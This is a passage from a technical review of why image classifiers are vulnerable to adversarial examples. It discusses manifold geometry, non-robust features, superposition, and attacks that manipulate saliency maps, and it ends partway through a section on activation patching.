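The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the point and the ellipsoid's centre differ by a squared distance of 1/6 on average. The second term is the distance left over in the other directions if the ellipsoid, whose average radius is R, isn't large enough to reach the point. With 3,072 dimensions and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509. In the researchers' simulation it fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. (The formula gives only about 11 for the same radii, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

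A squared distance of 50 is still an L2 distance of about 7, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues attacked failed on nearly every image at an L2 distance of 0.5. The toy case therefore explains a large drop in distance, but not why attacks this small work.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. As they had predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and those manifolds were further from random points. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250. The squared distance from random points ranged from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for horse, dog and deer looked like those animals, and these samples came from manifolds with participation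 ratios of 140 or less.

### Does high dimension cause the attacks?

The evidence from the 18 networks is correlational, because the researchers did not change the dimension of a network's manifold directly and then test whether attacks got harder. Adversarial training, the main defence on the leaderboard, could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. The correlation also does not hold closely in every case. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. Showing causation would require training networks to have a lower dimension without using attacked images, and finding that they resist attacks.

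Another problem with the sampling method is that every sample starts as noise, and a small change to noise is enough for an ordinary network to label it "cat" with 90% confidence. The resulting samples are still almost entirely noise. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 in the experiment, so for an ordinary network the estimate mostly describes the starting points. The noise has to change a great deal before a robust network becomes confident, so less of it survives and the participation ratio falls. The two predictions are therefore not independent, because samples that end up farther from their starting noise will tend to have a lower ratio.

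The participation ratio measures how evenly a particular set of samples is spread out, so "dimension" is also a loose word for it. In the strict sense, every perceptual manifold with any members has all 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and fragile networks. If a network gives a picture a 95% probability of being a cat, for example, a small enough change in any of the 3,072 directions will keep the probability above 90%.

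The 90% threshold adds a bias in the same direction. Ordinary networks often give their correct answers 95% confidence or more, but robust ones typically give 60% to 70%, so the threshold is much harder for a robust network to reach. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the runs starting from photographs instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked the originals, which supports the finding about distance. They did not compare dimensions in these runs, so it remains unclear how much the estimated dimension depends on starting from noise.

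Despite these objections, the region of inputs that an ordinary network assigns to any given class is still very close to a random point or an unrelated photograph. This describes the vulnerability more generally but doesn't explain why it exists.

### Training on attacked pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that attacks come from patterns in the data. The paper uses "feature" for any function that turns a picture into a number, whether or not a network has learned it. A feature is useful if this number is correlated with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if an attacker can cancel or reverse the correlation. Training favors anything that helps predict the label, so a classifier will learn both kinds.

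An example with two input features, x₁ and x₂, shows the incentive. Suppose that x₁ averages 1 and x₂ averages 0.1 for one class, and that they average −1 and −0.1 for the other. Both vary randomly around these averages, with standard deviations of 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. The two features are equally informative, and the most accurate classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, which is right 92% of the time. But a perturbation of length 0.2, almost all of it in x₂, is enough to move the average member of a class to the boundary. If the classifier ignores x₂, the perturbation must have length 1, but the classifier is right only 84% of the time.

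To find out whether real attacks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the perturbations were the only useful clue:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they picked a new class at random.
3. They ran PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 until the perturbed picture looked to the network like the new class.
4. They stored the perturbed picture with the new class as its label. To a person, a picture of a dog was still a dog, but its label might now be "ship".
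5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary, unperturbed pictures with correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. The labels in its training set had no connection with the animals and vehicles a person would see in the pictures, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. What it learned helped it recognise real dogs and ships, which would not have happened if the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the original network.

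In a harder version of the experiment, the new label was always the next class in the list, so all dogs had the same wrong label. The visible content predicted the training labels perfectly, so a network that relied on it would get every ordinary test picture wrong. Accuracy on those pictures was still 43.7%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% in the easier experiment and 64.4% in the harder one.

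Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they changed another, randomly chosen picture until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained (robust) network. The changed picture kept the features of the training picture that the robust network used, and little else from it. They then trained a new network on the changed pictures without any attacks. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The robust accuracy below is for L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

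| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ilyas and colleagues altered the proposed cause and the vulnerability changed, while the number of input dimensions stayed at 3,072 in every row. The perceptual manifold study lacks this kind of test. Because a robust network shaped the rebuilt pictures, they may have passed on more than a list of features, but training a different architecture on them gave the same results. The network trained on the rebuilt pictures was much less robust than the one used to make them, so filtering the data this way recovered only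 part of the protection.

### Replies and answers

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies, in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces the exchange. Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, by constructing adversarial examples that are faults of one classifier and not properties of the data. They were designed not to transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result. They replied that their experiments show that non-robust features cause some attacks and do not rule out other causes, but that networks will remain vulnerable as long as training lets them use such features. That answer is fair,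 but it means the title of their paper is too broad.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined whether the perturbations also carry a little robust information, such as a faint trace of a visible ship. It found that this leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy in the version with random labels. Leakage is a much weaker objection to the version with shifted labels, where robust features point to the wrong class, so relying on them lowers the test score.

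Another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, objected that the definition of a useful non-robust feature also covers a mixture of a useful robust signal and a useless fragile one, even though all the information comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues answered that networks trained on such mixtures would not do well on ordinary pictures, whereas their own networks did. They conceded that their definition is looser than what the experiments show. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned whether non-robust features are really useful, given that Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them from networks trained on labelled pictures.

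Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't explain why robust networks consistently have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. But that measurement may depend heavily on its starting points, so the objection is not yet a strong reason to reject the view that attacks come from patterns in the data.

### Where the predictions differ

The geometric arguments predict that attacks exist and roughly how large they need to be, but not their direction. They fit the results on untrained networks and on spheres, and the finding that attacks need less change per pixel in larger pictures. The data explanation can also fit this last finding, because sharper pictures may contain more faint patterns, but nobody could have predicted the finding from that explanation.

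Transfer between networks distinguishes the two explanations better. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.018. If each network's weak directions were unrelated to those of other networks, a perturbation made for one network would typically move a picture less than a fiftieth as far along another's weak direction, and transfer would be rare. Closeness to a boundary therefore can't explain transfer unless the two networks' boundaries also have similar positions. It also doesn't explain why two networks would make the same mistake, as the networks of Goodfellow and colleagues often did. If a picture of a dog is close to every other class, one network could just as easily classify it as a ship and another as a frog.

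The data account predicts both. Networks trained on the same kind of pictures learn many of the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that imitates the patterns for "ship" should make them all more likely to answer "ship". The account also predicts that perturbations that don't transfer will be useless as training data, as Nakkiran's were.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the link more directly by training five architectures on pictures that they had perturbed against a ResNet-50 and given shifted labels. The architectures that learned more from these pictures, as measured by accuracy on ordinary pictures, were also fooled more often after normal training by attacks made against the ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, and similarity to the ResNet-50 could also explain the result. An architecture that arranges information internally much as the ResNet-50 does might learn more easily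 from its perturbations and also share its weak directions, even if those directions came as much from the arrangement as from the data.

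## Do attacks exploit features that share directions inside the model?

A layer of a deep network has a fixed number of dimensions, one for each activation. If the network represents more features than that, some of them have to share dimensions, and changing one will disturb others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) called this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They demonstrated it in small networks and found preliminary evidence that it makes networks easier to attack.

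### More features than dimensions

The idea assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. Call the directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the strength of each feature in the current input. The activations are then

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A later layer can read off feature j by taking the dot product of h with v(j), which gives

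v(j) · h = a(j) + Σ a(i) · (v(j) · v(i)), summed over every other feature i

The first term is the feature's own activation. The rest is interference from the other features, each of which contributes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and v(j). If all the directions are at right angles, the overlaps are zero, but an n-dimensional space can hold only n such directions. The number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n, so allowing a little interference lets a network store far more features.

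Interference does less harm when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

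Neighbouring features in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while non-neighbouring features overlap by −0.81. An input that contains only feature 1, at strength 1, therefore gives the readouts 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If the network subtracts 0.31 from each and applies a ReLU, feature 1 comes out at 0.69 and the others at zero. But if feature 1 is absent and both its neighbours are present, their interference adds up to 0.62, and feature 1 appears to be present. Such combinations are rare in ordinary data when features are sparse, but an attacker can create them on purpose.

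### How small pushes add up

Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the network subtracts 0.3 from its readout. An ordinary input with two of the others at full strength produces interference of 0.2, which is below 0.3 and so has no effect. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 0.005 through each, or 0.5 in total, which is well above 0.3. Raising the target feature itself by 0.05 would have added only 0.05.

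This is the same sum as in the linear classifier, with overlaps in place of weights, but superposition also gives a reason for the "ship" score to depend slightly on hundreds of things unrelated to ships.

How much an attacker gains from interference depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, using the interference as well as the target multiplies the effect by 11. But the perturbation to the 100 features has an L2 length of 0.5, and pushing the target directly by that length would also add 0.5. The best mixture of the two adds 0.71, so under an L2 limit the interference increases the effect by only 41%. The example also lets the attacker set each feature freely, while a real attacker controls only the pixels.

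*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The perturbations were a tenth as long as the average input. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their work would carry over to real networks.

### The best attack on a two-layer network

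Stevinson and colleagues designed their toy task so that they could work out the correct answer again after any perturbation. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input x into m dimensions and reads k logits from them, where m is smaller than k:

h = Wₑx and z = W_d h

For an attack from class s to class t, the quantity to raise is the gap between their logits, z(t) − z(s) = (w(t) − w(s)) · h, where w(c) is the row of W_d that reads out class c. A perturbation δ moves h by Wₑδ, so the gap changes by

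(w(t) − w(s)) · Wₑδ = g · δ, where g = Wₑᵀ(w(t) − w(s))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors of fixed length is largest when they point the same way. The best perturbation with L2 norm at most ε is therefore δ = εg/‖g‖, which changes the gap by ε‖g‖.

Each entry of g is the dot product of w(t) − w(s) with the direction in which the network stores that input value. In the trained networks, this direction nearly matched the one that reads out the corresponding class. The best attack therefore also changes the evidence for classes other than s and t, in proportion to each class's overlap with w(t) − w(s).

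Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the evidence for the classes is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so class 2 is correct. The logits for classes 1 and 2 are 0.37 and 0.53. With a budget of 0.1, the best attack towards class 1 adds 0.05 to the first value, subtracts 0.05 from the second and adds 0.07 to the third. The evidence is now 0.35, 0.55 and 0.17, so class 2 is still correct, but the logits for classes 1 and 2 are 0.47 and 0.43, and the network predicts class 1.

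Half of that shift came from the third value, which does not affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71), it would overlap equally with the other two, and the best attack would not change the third value.

### Does the theory predict real attacks on the toy networks?

Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on the trained networks and measured the cosine similarity between its perturbations and the theoretically best ones. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had an average similarity of zero.

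This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. In a two-layer linear network, the loss gradient is always a weighted sum of vectors like g, one for each rival class, so PGD should end up close to g whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Square Attack is a more independent check because it uses only the network's output scores. It reached a similarity of 0.55 with 90 classes.

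Removing the compression, as in the test where all 1,000 attacks failed, checks the cause more directly. With as many dimensions as classes, the class directions were at right angles. The logits then rank the classes by their evidence, so a perturbation that changes the network's answer also changes the correct one. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the compression by degrees, and measured robust accuracy with a budget of 0.2:

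| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, the figures may fall short of 100% because the model makes mistakes even without an attack. The number of classes can't be the main reason for low robust accuracy, since ten classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 11.1% for eight classes in two dimensions. Adding classes could still lower robust accuracy even without superposition, because it gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for.

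How often attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on how similarly the networks arranged their classes. When the inputs were independent, each training run produced a different arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, different runs produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

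The theory predicts this because g depends only on dot products, and rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change them. Two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks. This adds a step to the explanation that attacks transfer between networks because their training data are similar. Similar data lead to similar internal arrangements, which have the same weak directions. But the experiment changed the arrangement by changing the data, so it doesn't show how much each contributes to transfer.

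### What happens in image classifiers?

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer just before the logits. The final weights contain one direction per class, so they didn't have to search for features. If an attack turns "truck" into "car", the overlap between each class's direction and w(car) − w(truck) predicts how that class's logit will move. They compared these predictions with the perturbation's effect on each logit, calculated from the logit's input gradient. They left out truck and car, where agreement is guaranteed. In one such attack, the perturbation also raised "ship" and lowered "horse".

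The table shows the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 2/255.

| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between prediction and attack | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

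The correlation also fell in two other architectures as the layer widened, from 0.80 to 0.33 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in an MLP-Mixer.

Some of the high correlation at width 2 comes from having only two dimensions. An attack that raises "car" over "truck" has to move the activations into the half of the plane that favours "car". If the ten class directions were evenly spaced and attacks moved the activations anywhere in that half, the average correlation would still be roughly 0.6. The observed 0.89 is higher, but it should be compared with 0.6 rather than zero. At width 10 the classes barely overlap, so the attack should have little effect on uninvolved classes, and the correlation is low, as the theory predicts.

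Robust accuracy is harder to reconcile with the toy results. The toy networks resisted every attack once their classes stopped overlapping, but the image classifiers remained just as fragile. Assuming that every picture the network got right under attack was one it also got right beforehand, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 80% at width 2 to 85% at width 10.

Robust accuracy stayed flat as the layer narrowed, while accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures fell from 77.2% to 50.2%. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably take the flat robust accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability isn't simply a loss of capacity. Overlap between class directions helps determine which other logits move during an attack, but the same figures show that it isn't what makes an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier easy to attack. The vulnerability must arise elsewhere, perhaps from superposition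 in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't measure.

Overlap can also appear without a narrow layer, but in tests by Stevinson and colleagues it was strong only under heavy regularisation. They trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions before the logits and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At the lowest setting, 29 directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the correlation was 0.14. At the highest, six directions were enough, and the correlation was 0.79.

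When a network has more outputs than dimensions to compute them from, the output directions can't all be at right angles to each other. A standard ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions. Interference is therefore unavoidable in these models, but this doesn't show that attacks on them depend on it.

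### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here an attack changes the input to increase the reconstruction error, and the L2 length of the change is limited to a tenth of the average input length. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition by adding up the squared weights in W and dividing by the number of dimensions. The vector for each learned feature has a length close to 1, so this gives roughly the number of learned features per dimension.

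Gorton and Lewis increased superposition by making the features sparser. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack from Elhage and colleagues. Vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the data on which the networks are attacked, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is.

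To test the reverse direction, Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained networks at the same levels of sparsity, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had twice as much average interference as the robust one. Robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number, as it did in Stevinson and colleagues' three-class example.

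Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the reduction in superposition under adversarial training at four levels of sparsity and proposed that it happens because the network drops its non-robust features. In a test with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. The test's design made this outcome likely, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2, while at the highest sparsity the attacker could change the input by about 1, enough to overwrite any of them. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that the reduction is repeatable than that the proposed explanation is correct.

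### Sparse autoencoders as a measure of superposition

Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so they could test only whether robustness affects it. They compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different levels of adversarial training. Nobody knows these networks' true features, so they used sparse autoencoders to estimate the amount of superposition.

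A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. It computes a strength for each direction, z = ReLU(Wh + b), and adds up z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. A common version trains on the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation vector and λ sets how strongly training favours using few directions. Another version, called TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths.

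With 8, 16 or 32 directions allowed at once, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition. More superposition means more features for the autoencoder to cover, more of them active at once and more confusion between overlapping directions, all of which should increase the reconstruction error. They standardised the activations to remove differences in scale, and wrote that they had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error.

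The autoencoder's error can also change for reasons other than superposition. It depends heavily on how many features are active at once. Suppose a layer has 64 features at right angles, so there is no superposition, and all of them are always active. An autoencoder limited to eight directions will rebuild this layer badly. If a layer instead has 128 features in 64 dimensions, it does have superposition, but an autoencoder could rebuild it almost perfectly when only one or two features are active at a time. Adversarial training could also lower the error by removing faint patterns from a network's activations, even if no features overlapped. Shi and colleagues also conclude that untested confounds of this kind limit what can be inferred about interference from the ResNet18 result.

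Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions each picture activated. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for ordinary pictures and 351 for pictures attacked with PGD. Interference would explain the increase, but so would an autoencoder that handles unfamiliar activations badly. The one-step gradient attack raised the average only to 128, so not every attack causes a large increase.

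### Can a network become more robust with more features?

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different answer from another measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but looked at how evenly a network uses the dictionary. If p(i) is direction i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i))

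Four equally used features give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give F = 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy networks, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken directly from the weights.

If superposition were the main source of vulnerability, adversarial training should lower F. It lowered F by up to 60% in networks trained to tell ten classes apart, but raised it to as much as double in networks trained on two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced F by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrower ones tended to lose them.

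These results count against the simple claim that robust networks have less superposition. They don't rule out a role for interference, because a network could add features while arranging them so that an attacker can't make their overlaps add up. F doesn't measure overlap directly. It also depends on dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing values only under identical settings. Reconstruction error depends on how well a few directions reconstruct the activations, while F depends on how evenly the network uses all the directions, so the two can disagree even when both are accurate.

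### A sufficient cause or the main one?

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a model vulnerable to attacks, and their toy experiments support this well. They expect an attack to use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. That may be interference between features in a tightly compressed network and something else in another network.

Gorton and Lewis go further, suggesting that superposition may be the primary cause and could account for every adversarial phenomenon they know of. In their account, perturbations look like noise because they push many unrelated features whose directions overlap. Ilyas and colleagues found that training a network on mislabelled attacked pictures teaches it to recognise ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis explain this by arguing that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features. These explanations are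 plausible, but they fit findings that were already known, and other accounts fit many of the same findings. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes in real networks.

Superposition can't be necessary for every attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 99% of digits under attack. Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition requires that several separate features be recoverable, which is impossible from this classifier's single score. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether superposition is necessary for attacks on deep networks, and how common the mechanism is. Bereska and colleagues propose altering a network's architecture to limit superposition and then measuring its robustness. This would isolate the effect of superposition only if the altered network had the same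 training data as the original and similar accuracy on unattacked inputs.

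## Can explanation tools be trusted to show what an attack did?

Geometry, training data and superposition are competing explanations of why networks are vulnerable to attack. Researchers have two general-purpose tools for studying what an attack on a single picture did to a particular network. An attribution map, or saliency map, scores each input value by its importance to the model's answer. With activation patching, researchers look for the components inside the network that passed on the attack's effect. Both tools always produce a result, but it can be misleading.

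### How an attribution map works

The simplest map is the input gradient, taken here for the logit z of the predicted class. Ignoring the signs and dividing by the total makes the scores add up to 1:

importance of value j = |∂z/∂x(j)| / Σ |∂z/∂x(i)|

Researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. This map can completely miss the effect of an attack if the attack switches a unit on, as happened with max(0, p + q − 1) when both inputs rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

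A method called integrated gradients deals with this by following a straight path from a reference input x₀ to the picture x:

attribution of value j = (x(j) − x₀(j)) × average of ∂z/∂x(j) along the path

The reference is often a black picture, but to explain an attack we can use the original picture as the reference and the attacked one as x. In the example, the unit is off for the first half of the path and has a gradient of 1 for each input in the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and each input moved by 0.2, so each gets 0.1. These add up to the whole change of 0.2, as integrated gradients guarantees for any network. The even split depends on the path, though. If we raised p first and then q, q would get all the credit.

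Liu and colleagues point out that this refinement has a counterpart among attacks, since an iterative attack such as PGD also follows a series of gradients.

Even a perfect map may be little help in understanding a perturbation spread over thousands of pixels. In the linear classifier with 3,072 input values, all the weights were the same size, so the correct map is a uniform grey. Any choice of the 1,000 most important values would be arbitrary, and changing only those would lower the score by 0.63, less than half of what it takes to flip the label. The map also leaves out the signs of the weights, which the whole attack depends on.

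### Changing the map but not the label

Maps can also depend on very small details of the input. Many image networks contain units that output the larger of two inputs. If the inputs are 0.51 and 0.50, the output is 0.51, and both the simple gradient and integrated gradients (with a reference of zero) give all the credit to the first input. If each input changes by 0.01, to 0.50 and 0.51, the output is the same but the second input gets all the credit.

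Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes like this in real image classifiers. Their attack resembles PGD, but it tries to change the map I instead of the label:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with δ within an L∞ budget and the predicted label unchanged

Here D measures how much two maps differ. One version of the attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifted the scores towards a region the researchers had chosen.

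"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested attacks on maps that show which pixels mattered most to a network's label. It used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, had classified correctly. The maps came from simple gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through the layers. Changing pixel brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255 moved the focus of one map from a truck to a cloud above it. The label didn't change in any of the pictures, and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to fool.

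After random noise of the same size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000. The noise changed scores locally but left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact, and the deliberate attacks disrupted the maps far more. Still, anyone who compares maps from before and after an attack should also compare them with maps made after random noise of the same size. Otherwise, a difference unrelated to the wrong label could be mistaken for its cause.

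Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility with second derivatives. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the table of second derivatives of the logit. In a linear model, H is zero, so the map never changes. Their simplest vulnerable model is g(w·x), a curved function of one weighted sum, but it doesn't quite fit their experiments, which divide each map by its total. A perturbation scales every entry of this model's gradient by the same factor, so the division cancels the change. The relative scores can shift only when a network combines units with different weights, as the larger-of-two unit does.

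They also stress that each map accurately describes the network's sensitivity at its own picture, and that this sensitivity differs sharply between two pictures that look the same. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an ordinary attack as pushing a picture across the decision boundary, and an attack on the map as moving the picture along the boundary's contour. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the directions that changed the map fastest were often nearly perpendicular to those that changed the prediction fastest. On its own, this is weak evidence for that description, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

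### Changing the label but not the map

An attacker may want the opposite result, a wrong label with a map that looks normal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack that minimises two losses together:

loss = (prediction loss for the chosen wrong class) + λ · (squared distance between the map and a chosen target map)

The constant λ sets how much weight the attack gives to the explanation map. The attack usually starts with several hundred steps of ordinary PGD to get the wrong label, and then optimizes for both the label and the map. It assumes full access to the classifier and the explanation method.

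The researchers attacked two widely used image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each. They chose four explanation methods that work in different ways: the simple gradient, class activation mapping (CAM), MASK and RTS. CAM adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their connection to the predicted class. MASK searches for the parts of the picture that lower the network's confidence most when replaced with noise. RTS trains a second network to predict the important region directly.

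When the target was the original picture's map, the attack produced the chosen wrong label in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the network and the method. The network's average confidence in that label was at least 98%. The table gives the average L1 distance per pixel between the attacked and original maps for the ResNet-50, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Explanation method | Ordinary PGD | Attack aimed at this method | Attacks aimed at the other three |
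|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.13 to 0.74 |

A second measure divides the area that two maps both highlight by the area that at least one of them highlights. If each map highlights 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. For MASK, the overlap with the original map was 21% under ordinary PGD and 65% under the combined attack. For RTS, it was 29% and 93%. Zhang and colleagues counted any overlap above 50% as plausible, a threshold borrowed from object detection, and all four methods averaged above it under the combined attack. When they repeated the test on a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions, every method averaged above 62%.

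The target map could also be unrelated to the picture. When the target was a randomly placed patch, the attack produced CAM maps only 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the original map. The attack had much less control over gradient maps, which were 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the original.

Integrated gradients constrains such an attack because its attributions must add up to the change in output. If an attack raises the probability of "airliner" by 0.9, the absolute values of the attributions, measured from the original picture, must total at least 0.9. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to show that the attacker's two goals conflict, but they add that the constraint may be loose. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the average attribution could be as small as 0.000006, too small to see on a heat map.

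They suggest that the attack succeeds because each method captures only one aspect of how the network behaves. The last column of the table supports this, since fooling one method mostly failed to fool the others. Using several methods together might detect the attack, but the methods can also disagree about ordinary pictures, and the attacker could add all of them to the loss.

These results are a smaller problem for someone studying an ordinary attack than for someone relying on maps as a defence. PGD isn't designed to preserve the map, and the distances in the table show that the map usually changes. Still, a normal-looking map is no evidence that the network is using the picture normally. The figures come from older convolutional networks and may not carry over to newer models or explanation methods.

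### Activation patching

Activation patching changes something inside the network and records the result, so it gives more direct evidence about causes than a map does. To study an attack on a picture, it would go like this:

1. Run the network on the original picture and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the attacked picture and record the output.
3. Run it on the attacked picture again, but replace the activation of one component, such as a layer, with the saved one. Everything after that component is recomputed.
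4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards the original.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other components.

The size of the effect depends on the measure used in step 4. In the toy classifier, the attack changed the logits for pig, airliner and dog from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 3 and 0. Suppose that restoring one layer's activation brings them to 3, 2.5 and 0. The last row of the table uses KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

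| Measure | Original | Attacked | One activation restored | Share of the effect undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig logit minus airliner logit | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Probability of "pig" | 94% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
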